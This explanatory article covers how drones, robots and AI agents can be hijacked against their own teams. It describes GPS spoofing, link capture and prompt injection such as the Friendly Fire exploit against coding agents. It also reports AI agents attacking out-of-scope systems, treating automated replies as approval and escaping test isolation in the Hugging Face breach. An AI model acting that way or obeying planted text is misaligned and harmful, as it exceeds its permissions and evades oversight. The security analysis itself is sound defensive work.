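# Hijacked AI Systems Turned Against Their Own Teams

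## What it means for a trusted machine to be turned against its own side

An AI system is hijacked when an outside party gains control over what it does while the system keeps its place and its rights in its team. The team may be a crew with an armed drone, warehouse staff with their robots, or office programs that pass work to one another. An outside party is anyone without the right to direct the system. It may be another AI, since AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations in 2026. The subject falls partly under computer security and partly under the older military problem of friendly fire, in which a force attacks its own or allied people or equipment. Hijacking matters more as armed forces and companies let machines act without a person approving each step.

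### A team of two people and a drone

A team might consist of two people and one armed drone. The operator is responsible for directing the drone. The navigator plans the route and keeps track of where friendly people and vehicles are. The drone has several subsystems, which are parts that each do one job. An AI pilot flies the aircraft, a target recogniser labels what the camera picks up, and a weapon release fires a missile when it receives a valid command.

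The drone takes in its surroundings through sensors, such as its camera and satellite-navigation receiver. The operator sends orders and receives video over the command link, a radio connection to the aircraft. The AI pilot includes a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to respond to text with text. Here, it turns the operator's plain-English orders into flight instructions.

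An agent is a software system or machine that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence. The AI pilot is an agent because it works out the path when given a ridge to reach. The target recogniser barely counts as one, because it only attaches labels. Authority is what a part can do without anyone else's consent. The weapon release has authority over the missiles, and the AI pilot has authority over the aircraft's movement. The target recogniser has authority over neither, although the operator acts on its labels.

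The authority of the drone as a whole depends on its mode of operation. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Even a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise possible targets and point them out to the operator. A hijacker who controls only the target recogniser could therefore have it label the navigator's truck as an enemy vehicle, and the operator might approve the shot in good faith.

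### Four conditions

A hijacked machine harms its own team only when four conditions hold together:

- the hijacker has access to the machine or to some part of it;
- the hijacked part has the authority to do harm;
- the team trusts that part;
- the harm comes faster than the team corrects it.

If any one of them is missing, the attack fails to harm the team through its own machine, though the team may still lose the machine.

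An attacker can gain access through a drone's signals, networks or software, or through what its AI reads or learned from, and may gain access to only part of the aircraft. An attacker can also get in through a person. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical security robot whose manufacturer guaranteed it to be hack-proof. Its administrator opens an advertising brochure tailored to her hobby, and malware in the brochure steals her password. Whoever buys the password can take over the robot with full privileges. The robot would keep patrolling the same building, and the company's other security systems would still trust it.

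A second scenario in the same report falls just outside the definition. An assassin buys a cleaning robot of the brand that a ministry uses. The robot follows the ministry's own machines into the building, cleans alongside them for a while, and then carries a bomb to the minister. The staff trust it and it does great harm, but it is an impostor rather than a hijacked member of the team. Checking which robots belong in the building might have stopped it, but better protecting the ministry's own robots against intrusion would not have.

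The harm a hijacked system could do depends on how much authority it has. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published by the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) uses the term "inherent hazard" for what could happen if a system performs its task wrongly, given the task and the surroundings. An autonomous weapon with 2,000-pound bombs has a greater inherent hazard than one with a taser. In the drone team, a hijacker who controls the AI pilot but not the weapon release cannot fire, but could still fly the aircraft into people. A hijacker who controls only the weapon release has to wait until the drone happens to point at something he wants to hit.

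Trust is a less obvious condition, but it matters even when a drone can fire without approval, because it keeps the team within the drone's reach. The operator and the navigator stand in the open beneath the aircraft, give it their positions and do not shoot at it as they would at an enemy drone. A trusted agent is one whose messages and actions the rest of the team accepts without checking each one, and a team that checked everything would gain little from the machine.

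People who receive false orders can sometimes recognize them. Scharre observed in 2016 that soldiers who heard a radio order to attack friendly forces might well ignore it as a clumsy enemy ruse, and that they could dismiss target coordinates that turned out to be their own base. The autonomous systems he was discussing could not consider the wider context in that way. A newer drone with a language model on board might catch some absurd orders, but it would also read more material in which a hijacker could place instructions.

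The last condition is about time. Scharre used the term "damage potential" for the harm a system can do between when it starts to behave wrongly and when a human operator can correct it. For a weapon, this depends on its inherent hazard, the delay before correction, the speed of engagements, its ammunition and its geographic reach. Suppose the drone carries four missiles and can fire one every thirty seconds. If the operator needs ninety seconds to notice the hijack and disable the weapon, the drone will have fired three missiles. After two minutes it will have fired all four, and disabling it will be too late to stop any of them. If the drone needs approval before each shot and the operator refuses the first, it fires none.

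Scharre distinguished three kinds of human control that bear on this delay. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it continues unless the supervisor intervenes, and with a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene in time. The boundary between the last two is not sharp. A steering wheel in a self-driving car gives an inattentive passenger in dense highway traffic "merely the illusion of control", in his words, but an attentive driver in a slow car may be able to use the same wheel to prevent a lot of damage.

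The trust and time conditions are also linked, because an operator who trusts the drone more will take longer to suspect it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on autonomous lethal engagements, says militaries most want autonomy where decisions must be fast or communications fail. It finds that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, is also most intense in those circumstances. If that is right, both conditions would be easiest for a hijacker to meet in the missions for which commanders value the drone most.

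### Malfunctions, targeting errors and misdirected goals

A drone that attacks its own team looks much the same from the ground whatever the cause, but the causes differ in who, if anyone, is directing it.

Nobody directs a malfunction. It happens because a part breaks or the software contains a mistake. Scharre's example is the first Pacific deployment of the F-22 fighter, when eight aircraft crossed the international date line and all their onboard computer systems shut down. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to the crossing. Such a fault occurs wherever the conditions for it arise, whereas a hijacker picks the moment and the target, and can change methods when the team responds. Malfunctions and hijackings may still have the same cause, because a coding mistake that crashes a computer one day can let an intruder in on another.

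In an ordinary targeting error, the rightful operators are in control, and the system or the person using it mistakes a friend for an enemy. This can happen even when nothing is broken. In 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down an allied Tornado aircraft in this way, with no intruder involved.

Official language does not always distinguish malfunctions from attacks. A Department of Defense directive defines "failure" to include human error, malfunctions, coding errors, enemy cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys. This broad definition is reasonable for the directive's purpose, which is to reduce unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. Such an engagement does the same harm whatever its cause. The definition is less helpful to a team that has to decide in the next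 minute whether to restart a drone or treat every message from it as hostile.

Only some of the enemy actions on that list are hijacks. Jamming, which drowns out a signal, may leave the drone without orders, but it doesn't let the enemy control what the drone does next. Spoofing, which sends false signals that a receiver takes for real ones, can amount to a hijack, because a sender who uses false satellite positions to steer the aircraft where they want it controls its movement without touching its software. Decoys are harder to classify. A single inflatable tank that draws a missile causes a targeting error, but an opponent who can predict how the recogniser will behave well enough to choose its targets repeatedly has arguably taken control. Scharre calls this exploitation of a system's predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking".

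People most often confuse a hijack with a misdirected goal, in which the machine works and no outsider is involved, but its own developers have set a flawed objective. In a paper on military uses of AI, the digital-rights group EFF lists vulnerability to hacking and the unpredictable dynamics of reinforcement learning as separate dangers. In reinforcement learning, a system is trained by trying out actions and comes to favour those that earn points.

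The best-known illustration is a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* reproduces the society's account of his remarks. In the story, a simulated drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final yes or no. The drone earned points for each site destroyed. The operator sometimes refused permission, which kept it from earning points, so it "killed the operator". After the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

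The simulation never took place, according to both Hamilton and the Air Force. On 2 June 2023 the society added a notice to its website in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson told Full Fact that the service had conducted no such simulation (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, 2023). Full Fact could not verify every simulation the Air Force might have run, but with the original source withdrawn, it found no evidence that the events had occurred. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that. This is an opinion about how such training might go wrong, and the story adds no evidence for it.

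Even if Hamilton's story had been true, it would not have described a hijack, because nobody outside the team gained control of the drone. The drone pursued the goal its trainers had set further than they intended. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* compares it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined paperclip maker, an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips and which would do better without humans, because they might switch it off. Hamilton's story meets three of the four conditions, authority, trust and speed, but lacks access by an outsider. If an intruder had changed the scoring to reward killing the operator, the same behaviour would have been a hijack.

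The overlap between hijacks and malfunctions means that some safeguards work against both. The War Zone asked why the imagined drone only lost points for attacking friendly forces, when a geofence (a software boundary that the weapon cannot fire across) could have prevented such attacks. It also asked whether a separate remote kill switch might have ended the episode. A geofence limits what the drone is allowed to do, and a kill switch shortens the time to correction, so either can protect the team before anyone knows why the drone is misbehaving. Keeping intruders out protects the team only against a hijack. However, a hijacker may also attack the safeguards, for instance by feeding the geofence a false position, which a malfunction would do only by accident.

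### Early statements of the scenario

The first version of the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designs that minimise failures leading to unintended engagements "or to loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version refers instead to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which arguably covers more, since a spoofer can interfere without taking control. Neither phrase specifies what the outsiders would do with the weapon.

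In 2016, Scharre warned of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of autonomous weapons turn on friendly forces. He listed hacking as one possible cause, along with enemy manipulation of the weapons' behaviour, unexpected interactions with the environment and software errors. He added that adversaries would have strong incentives to bring it about. He argued that a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every other weapon of the same type, so a military has to consider the combined damage that all the weapons of that type in operation could do.

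Two years later, Brundage and colleagues described a worst case in which an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons leads to large-scale friendly fire or attacks on civilians. They noted that AI systems have weaknesses that people do not share. For example, changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign can make a self-driving car's software take it for something else, while a human driver still sees a stop sign. They added that if a single AI system on a central server controls many robots, one successful attack on it reaches every robot. If each robot carries its own copy of the same AI, one attack can still make them fail together, provided they all receive the same input.

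That proviso matters for the drone team. Twenty drones with identical target recognisers share any flaw in the recogniser, but a misleading pattern painted on one truck affects only the drones that see it. If all twenty take their orders from one compromised server, the attacker can misdirect them all without each having to see such a pattern. With the figures used earlier, four missiles each and one shot every thirty seconds, they could fire sixty missiles in ninety seconds, compared with three for a single drone. A force of twenty human crews would be harder to turn in this way, because the attacker would have to deceive each crew.

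These warnings overlap, so they carry less weight than independent ones would. Scharre is one of the 2018 report's 26 authors, and the report cites his study as the earlier analysis of how someone might subvert autonomous weapons. Both works discuss what could happen, and neither reports an actual case. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from the US defence research organisation CNA, examined commonly voiced fears about military AI and judged the real risk from them, in civilian casualties and friendly fire, to be low, partly on the grounds that critics overlook how militaries use weapons as part of a larger process for delivering force. That judgement concerned common fears about AI in general, not hijacking in particular. The reasoning is persuasive as long as the larger process includes people who can refuse a shot or stop the weapon in time, and it weakens as militaries remove those people from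 the process.

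## Taking over a machine through its signals, networks and software

An outsider can attack a drone through its sensors, its command link, or the computers aboard it and on the ground. The route determines what the hijacker controls. False sensor data changes where the drone flies, and a captured link lets the hijacker give it orders. Breaking into the computers can give the hijacker control of the software that carries out those orders and the screen the operator watches.

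### False satellite positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. GPS, the American system, broadcasts encrypted signals for the armed forces and open ones for everyone else. In 2012 the open signals carried no digital signature, so a civilian receiver could not verify the sender from the signal itself, a weakness that spoofing exploits.

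Crude fake satellite signals make a receiver's reported position jump, or drown out the real signals. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe a smoother method they developed at the University of Texas at Austin. The false signals at first match the real ones so closely that the receiver's output does not change. Once the false signals are slightly stronger, the receiver follows them, and the sender can gradually shift the reported position.

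The drone's own autopilot then steers it off course. If the operator has told the drone to hover over a ridge and the false signals show it drifting north, the autopilot corrects by flying south. The drone leaves the ridge while its instruments show it returning.

The Texas team tested this outdoors on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's own unmodified Hornet Mini, a drone about five feet long and ten pounds, similar to those that police forces used. It hovered about 60 feet up, some 620 metres from a transmitter on a hilltop. The false signals captured its receiver immediately. When they made the drone appear to be rising, the autopilot made it descend.

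The Hornet Mini measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height from GPS. However, its software also used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the height, then corrected the prediction with the altimeter. The false speed was enough to force the drone down in the last three captures. A second sensor protects a machine less than its owner might expect if the software blends that sensor's readings with false ones.

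The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* describes the test as the first known unequivocal demonstration that someone can commandeer a drone by spoofing its GPS. The control was brief, though, and a safety pilot stood by to stop the drone drifting away, because the false signals had broken the feedback loop that the autopilot used to hold its position. The spoofer's operator then has to hold the drone in place, and needs to know its true position to within metres at every moment. To steer it precisely, the operator also has to model how the autopilot will react and estimate the position it is steering towards. Shepard and colleagues concluded that making a drone crash is not difficult but that fine control is. A hijacker therefore needs much less skill to crash the drone team's aircraft than to fly it into the navigator.

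In 2012 the same researchers estimated that more than 100 people in universities around the world could build a spoofer as good as theirs with a year of dedicated work. An off-the-shelf signal simulator would not capture a receiver as smoothly, but it could still confuse a commercial drone. The estimate is old, and even then the researchers expected the spread of software-defined receivers to make spoofers easier to build.

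They recommended requiring civilian drones heavier than 18 pounds to carry navigation systems that resist or detect spoofing, ideally with a way to keep flying without GPS. The Hornet Mini would have been exempt. A weight limit makes sense if the main worry is a collision with an airliner, but people working directly beneath a drone have reason to care about ten-pound ones too.

### Why steering a drone does not fire its weapons

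The White Sands test concerned only the aircraft's movement. A spoofer who captures the receiver can fly the aircraft into something, lead it away or land it among enemies, but cannot order it to shoot, because releasing a weapon requires a valid command and spoofing supplies only a false position.

The spoofer might still influence where a shot lands. If the operator approves an attack on a point on the map, and the drone aims by calculating the direction from its own false position, the missile could land in the wrong place. To exploit this, the spoofer would need the operator to order a shot at a useful moment, and would have to predict how the false position would affect where the missile lands. It would also fail if the drone aimed by its camera.

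An autonomous weapon is more exposed. If its software lets it attack anything that resembles a vehicle in a certain area, false signals could make it treat the team's own camp as part of that area. The spoofer still could not fire the missiles, but the drone would already be authorized to fire them and would do so in the wrong place. This is an inference from how such weapons work, and the Texas experiments did not test it.

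### Iran's claim about the RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170, a US surveillance drone that Shepard and colleagues attribute to the Central Intelligence Agency. The drone had only minor damage to its undercarriage. An Iranian engineer claimed in an interview that his side had first jammed the link to the American operators, which made the drone fly home to Afghanistan by GPS alone. He said they then sent it false coordinates, so that it landed in Iran as if it had reached its base.

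Iran had the aircraft, but how it got there is disputed. A CIA drone should have been navigating by the encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. Some experts have suggested, however, that if the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian GPS, jamming the military signals and spoofing the civilian ones might have worked. Neither Texas account cites public evidence that the RQ-170 had such a fallback. The Texas researchers call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", and their university's account treats them as unproven.

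The White Sands test showed that a spoofer can capture a civilian receiver, which is only one step in the Iranian story. It did not involve military signals, a long flight or a landing. However, the engineer's version needs less precise steering than it might seem to, because the drone's autopilot would have handled the landing. The light damage fits that version, but it would also fit a malfunction that ended in a soft landing.

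The claim is useful even if it is false, because it describes a weakness that a designer can check for. Flying home is a sensible response to a lost link, but if the return depends entirely on a signal that an enemy can imitate, the enemy can choose when the drone starts relying on that signal by jamming the link. Even if the engineer's whole account were true, the Americans would have lost an aircraft without having it turned against them.

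### A captured command link

Someone who captures the command link can send orders that the drone accepts as the operator's. The hijacker can then do anything the operator can do over that link, including firing missiles if the weapon release is controlled the same way. This makes a captured link potentially much worse than a spoofed receiver. The AI pilot would carry out the hijacker's orders just as it would the operator's, since every part of the aircraft would be working normally.

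Jamming a link is easier than capturing it, because a jammer only has to make noise, while a hijacker must send messages that pass the drone's checks. Encryption hides what a message contains, and authentication shows that it came from somebody who holds the right secret key. A drone that uses neither will accept commands from anyone who transmits on the right frequency in the right format. If it uses both properly, the hijacker needs the key, a flaw in the checks, or the operator's equipment. A hijacker who has the operator's equipment can send messages as valid as the operator's, so the radio security no longer helps the team.

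Drone links also carry video and measurements back to the ground. If a hijacker controls only the commands sent to the drone, the operator still receives accurate video and can see that the drone is flying the wrong way. A hijacker who also controls the return signal could hide this by sending false video and measurements.

Wesson and Humphreys (2013), writing in Scientific American, called for securing the radio signals that guide drones against people who might want to take control of a drone, "perhaps to use it as a weapon of terror". Their warning is about what could happen, and it carries less weight than the field test that supports the warnings about spoofing.

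### Breaking into the computers

A break-in can give the hijacker more than either radio attack, depending on which computer is breached. On the aircraft, the hijacker gains only the authority of the breached subsystem, so the AI pilot's computer gives no control of the missiles unless it can also issue a firing command. A break-in to the ground computer may let the hijacker issue orders and alter the display at the same time, for every drone that computer serves. Brundage and colleagues warned about this single-server case in 2018. The hijacker does not need to be near the drones to carry it out.

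Robots are exposed in a similar way, since they too consist of many small computers passing data between sensors and motors. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) examined the Unitree G1, a walking robot already on sale. It has 43 degrees of freedom (independent ways its joints can move), a camera, voice control and a connection to cloud servers. He took a G1 apart, extracted its complete file system, watched its network traffic while it ran and analysed its encryption.

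He found that the robot stayed connected to outside servers and sent them sound, images, spatial data and the state of its motors, without asking or telling the user. He also found that the manufacturer had protected the robot's configuration with two layers of encryption but had used fixed keys, so someone with a copy of the files could decrypt them away from the robot. He credited the G1 with an unusual encryption design and well-organised internal services, but found weaknesses in how the manufacturer had implemented the design.

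The data stream matters to a team working alongside such a robot even if nobody takes control of its movements, because anyone who could read it might learn where people stand, what they say and when the building is empty. Unitree also advertises continuous software updates over the internet. An intruder in the update service could in principle change the software on many robots at once, though the findings above do not show that anybody has done so.

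Mayoral-Vilches ran an AI agent for security work on the G1 and used it "to map and prepare exploitation" of the manufacturer's cloud systems. In his view, this illustrates how a compromised humanoid could move from covert data collection to active attacks. The demonstration shows that a humanoid's computer can host an agent that explores other systems. It did not include a break-in, however, and he only infers that such a robot could go on to attack its owner's network. He also started with the robot in his possession, so the study is weaker evidence about how easily a stranger could get into one remotely.

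Both of the dangers he describes, spying and attacks on computer systems, use the robot as a computer with cameras and a trusted place in the building, and neither requires it to strike anybody. He quotes a review in which Surve and colleagues acknowledged that no major, publicly documented cyberattack had yet targeted a humanoid. He replies that hands-on work tends to find faults that theory misses, and points to Quarta and colleagues, who found hidden ways into industrial robot controllers and ways to bypass their authentication. He adds that researchers had already classified more than 1,000 robot vulnerabilities by 2020, and that flaws stay unfixed for several years on average because vendors are slow to take responsibility.

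Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, a robot security company, and he concludes that humanoids need AI-based defences, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. His measurements deserve more confidence than his forecast, because other people with a G1 can repeat them.

### When the hijacker is an AI

Until recently, attacks on computers needed a skilled person willing to spend days on them. An AI that could do this work alone would make attacks cheaper and could carry out many at once. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results on the separate questions of whether an AI can break into a network without help and whether it would do so unasked.

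In spring 2026, the main test of a complete attack used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed, completing the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* gives figures from a May AISI update, but marks them as unconfirmed. It reports that Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first frontier model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in about 3 of 10. Cooling Tower is closer to hijacking a machine, since industrial control systems run physical equipment.

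The Last Ones was an easy target compared with a well-run company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a description of it as a "small, weakly defended network". AISI then built harder targets, and on 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest so far, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that security specialists reviewed the design of this simulated network and that nobody deliberately planted a way in.

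Two OpenAI models defeated AISI's hardened test network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it.

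The test favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that block such requests in the public versions. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. The network was small, lacked some standard Windows protections and had no connection to cloud services, which most real organisations use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

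For a team with a drone, Zero Energy's most important omission was human monitoring. It had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff and no one to respond to an alarm. The fifteen hours in this case and the ninety seconds in which the drone in the earlier example fired three missiles belong to different stages of an attack. The break-in comes first and harms nobody by itself. A team that monitors its ground computers may therefore have hours to find the intruder, rather than the seconds it would have if it watched only the drone.

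### Attacks that nobody requested

The models in Zero Energy followed AISI's instructions. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in September 2026, tested what models do when an attack would help them but falls outside their instructions. The test gave models a difficult security exercise and a list of systems they were allowed to attack. Earlier attempts had failed, and the models appeared to have internet access that someone had left on by accident. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so the models being tested could not reach any real system.

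A supply-chain attack targets software that the victim uses rather than the victim directly. This is a plausible way into a drone or robot, since their software commonly includes components that outsiders maintain. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra went as far as trying to place malicious code in an outside project in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, although AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes these as completed attacks, but the AISI report's description of that stage also covers attempts that the project's simulated maintainer blocked.

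Clearer instructions made attacks much less frequent. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced them, GPT-6 Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49.

Asking for permission helped less, and a drone that asks before it shoots gives little protection if the reply is automated. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, it received an automatic message telling it to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this message as permission, sometimes after noting in its written reasoning that no human had sent it.

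Souly and colleagues had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to stop this kind of activity, and they think the filters would probably have blocked much of it. Their main doubt is whether the model acted differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. It often wrote about that possibility and sometimes used it to justify an attack. They could not tell how much of the increase from one model to the next came from this suspicion. They still consider the behaviour worrying, partly because the model also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a later AISI study, found that most of the models it tested sometimes carried out such attacks in simulation, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often.

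The doubt about simulations matters less because something similar has happened outside them. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security exercises, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters off, took the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

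### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents breaking into another organisation also dates from July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal security tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that was running with reduced safeguards.

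OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what had happened. Fortune (2026) reports that their analysis covers only 7 to 13 July and focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board, but the trouble had begun before then. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

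The agents do not seem to have been trying to damage Hugging Face. OpenAI described their actions as an attempt to solve the test they had been given. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. This is more reassuring about motive than about security, since a break-in with a harmless goal gives the same access as a hostile one.

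The incident also has features of both a misdirected goal and a hijack. OpenAI's own agents pursued a task further than anyone had intended and, as outsiders to Hugging Face, gained control of systems they had no right to use. This meets the first of the four conditions for a hijack that harms the team, access, but the agents did not use Hugging Face's machines against its staff.

Help Net Security lists two later cases. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, and an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and reached files that were not public. In late November 2026, an attack that news reports described as AI-powered disrupted the online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* notes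 that the government had not yet identified who was behind it. "AI-powered" could mean an AI acting alone or a criminal using one as a tool, so this attack cannot yet count as a case of an AI hijacker.

### From office networks to weapons

According to their reports, none of these tests and incidents involved a weapon. The goal in Zero Energy was to obtain an administrator's password data in a simulated Windows network. Reaching that goal does not show that an AI can capture an encrypted radio link, alter an aircraft's software or produce a command that a weapon-release system will accept. Cooling Tower comes closer to physical equipment, but it was also a simulation, and its published success rate is unconfirmed.

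The gap may be narrower for control stations on the ground. If a drone's station runs on ordinary computers connected to an ordinary network, the skills that the models showed in Zero Energy would apply fairly directly. An AI that took over the station would have the operator's authority without having to attack the aircraft. What it could do with that authority would depend on which commands the station can send without a second person's consent.

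No public report known by early October 2026 describes an AI that seized a weapon and fired it at its owners. The later reports on Zero Energy and the Department for Work and Pensions concern computer networks, so they don't show whether a military case has occurred since. A lack of reports is also weaker evidence that nothing happened when the potential victim is an armed force rather than a company. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in the same month it happened, but an armed force whose drone had turned on its own soldiers would have strong reasons to keep the cause secret.

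## Taking over an AI through what it reads or was trained on

The attacks described so far need a forged signal, a captured link or a way into a computer. But part of a language model's job is to read material that strangers have written, so anyone who can place text where the model will read it can try to give it orders. This is called prompt injection, and its aim is to make the model follow the planted instructions instead of its user's. It can happen even when the drone team's radio link and computers are secure.

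### Why a model confuses material with orders

Most software keeps commands separate from the material it works on. If someone opens a letter containing the sentence "delete every file" in a word processor, the program just displays the sentence, because it takes commands only from menus and keys. But a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the document the user wants summarised as one long sequence of words and word fragments, and it produces a suitable continuation of the whole sequence.

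Developers insert markers to show where each part of the model's input begins. They also train the model to put the developer's rules above the user's requests, and both above anything in outside material. The training makes the model likely to follow this order, but nothing enforces it. Language models have no equivalent of the authentication key that lets a radio reject orders from unauthorized senders. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

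Some tasks require an AI agent to follow instructions in outside text, such as installing a program according to its manual, so the agent cannot ignore all such instructions. It has to judge which ones serve the user's purpose, and the hijacker writes text designed to pass that judgement.

### From planted text to harmful action

Suppose the drone's AI pilot checks local airspace notices before each flight, and anyone can submit one. A hijacker submits a routine-looking notice with a false requirement that aircraft land in a certain field. The operator then orders a flight to the ridge. When the AI pilot fetches the notices, the hijacker's sentence enters the same sequence as the operator's order.

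If the model treats the sentence as a valid rule, it plans a route to the field, and the flight controls carry out the plan. The operator might even receive an explanation that the drone is complying with an airspace notice. That would sound responsible, and it would accurately report the AI pilot's conclusion.

As with a break-in, the hijacker gains only the AI pilot's authority. Office agents usually have authority over messages and files, so theft is the more likely result. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an injected instruction send out data without the user doing anything. An agent that shares what it reads with other agents may also pass on the planted instruction.

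### The Friendly Fire exploit

In July 2026 Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, published an attack on agents that people use for protection. The institute's *Exploit Brief* describes the attack, whose public code is named Friendly Fire. The attack targeted two widely used programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both companies promote such agents for finding security flaws in software written by others.

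Milanov and Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, a freely available library for looking up geographic coordinates, and added a malicious program and some files that made it look like an ordinary part of the project's security testing. They then asked the agent to test the library's security. The agent read the planted documentation, inspected the malicious program, judged it safe and ran it on the user's own machine without asking for the user's approval.

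The attack worked on Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf had designed it for Sonnet 4.6 and did not have to change it for the other models. They used the agents as installed, without extra components, in modes that let an agent work for long periods without interruption. In these modes, a separate AI classifier decides which commands can run and which need further approval.

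Neither the classifiers nor the agents' own inspection stopped the malicious program. Sonnet 5 sometimes noticed that the planted files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that they were inconsistent with each other, but both ran the program anyway. When Milanov and Khlaaf asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, neither model found them. Claude Code asks users to confirm that they trust a folder, but this attack did not depend on the kind of configuration file that the warning covers.

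Earlier in 2026, the maintainer of a testing tool called jqwik had hidden an instruction in it for AI agents to delete code, and Claude Code detected and stopped this cruder attack. The Friendly Fire text was harder to recognise as an attack because it contained no obvious order and made running the program look like a sensible step in the user's task.

Milanov and Khlaaf also argue that two other protections would be insufficient. One is a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer that limits the damage the agent can do. They point to earlier flaws in Claude Code's sandbox that could have let code escape, but their own attack did not attempt an escape. The other is human approval of each action, which they expect to fail because people tire of approving requests and come to trust the machine. Both arguments are plausible, but they tested only the classifiers and the models.

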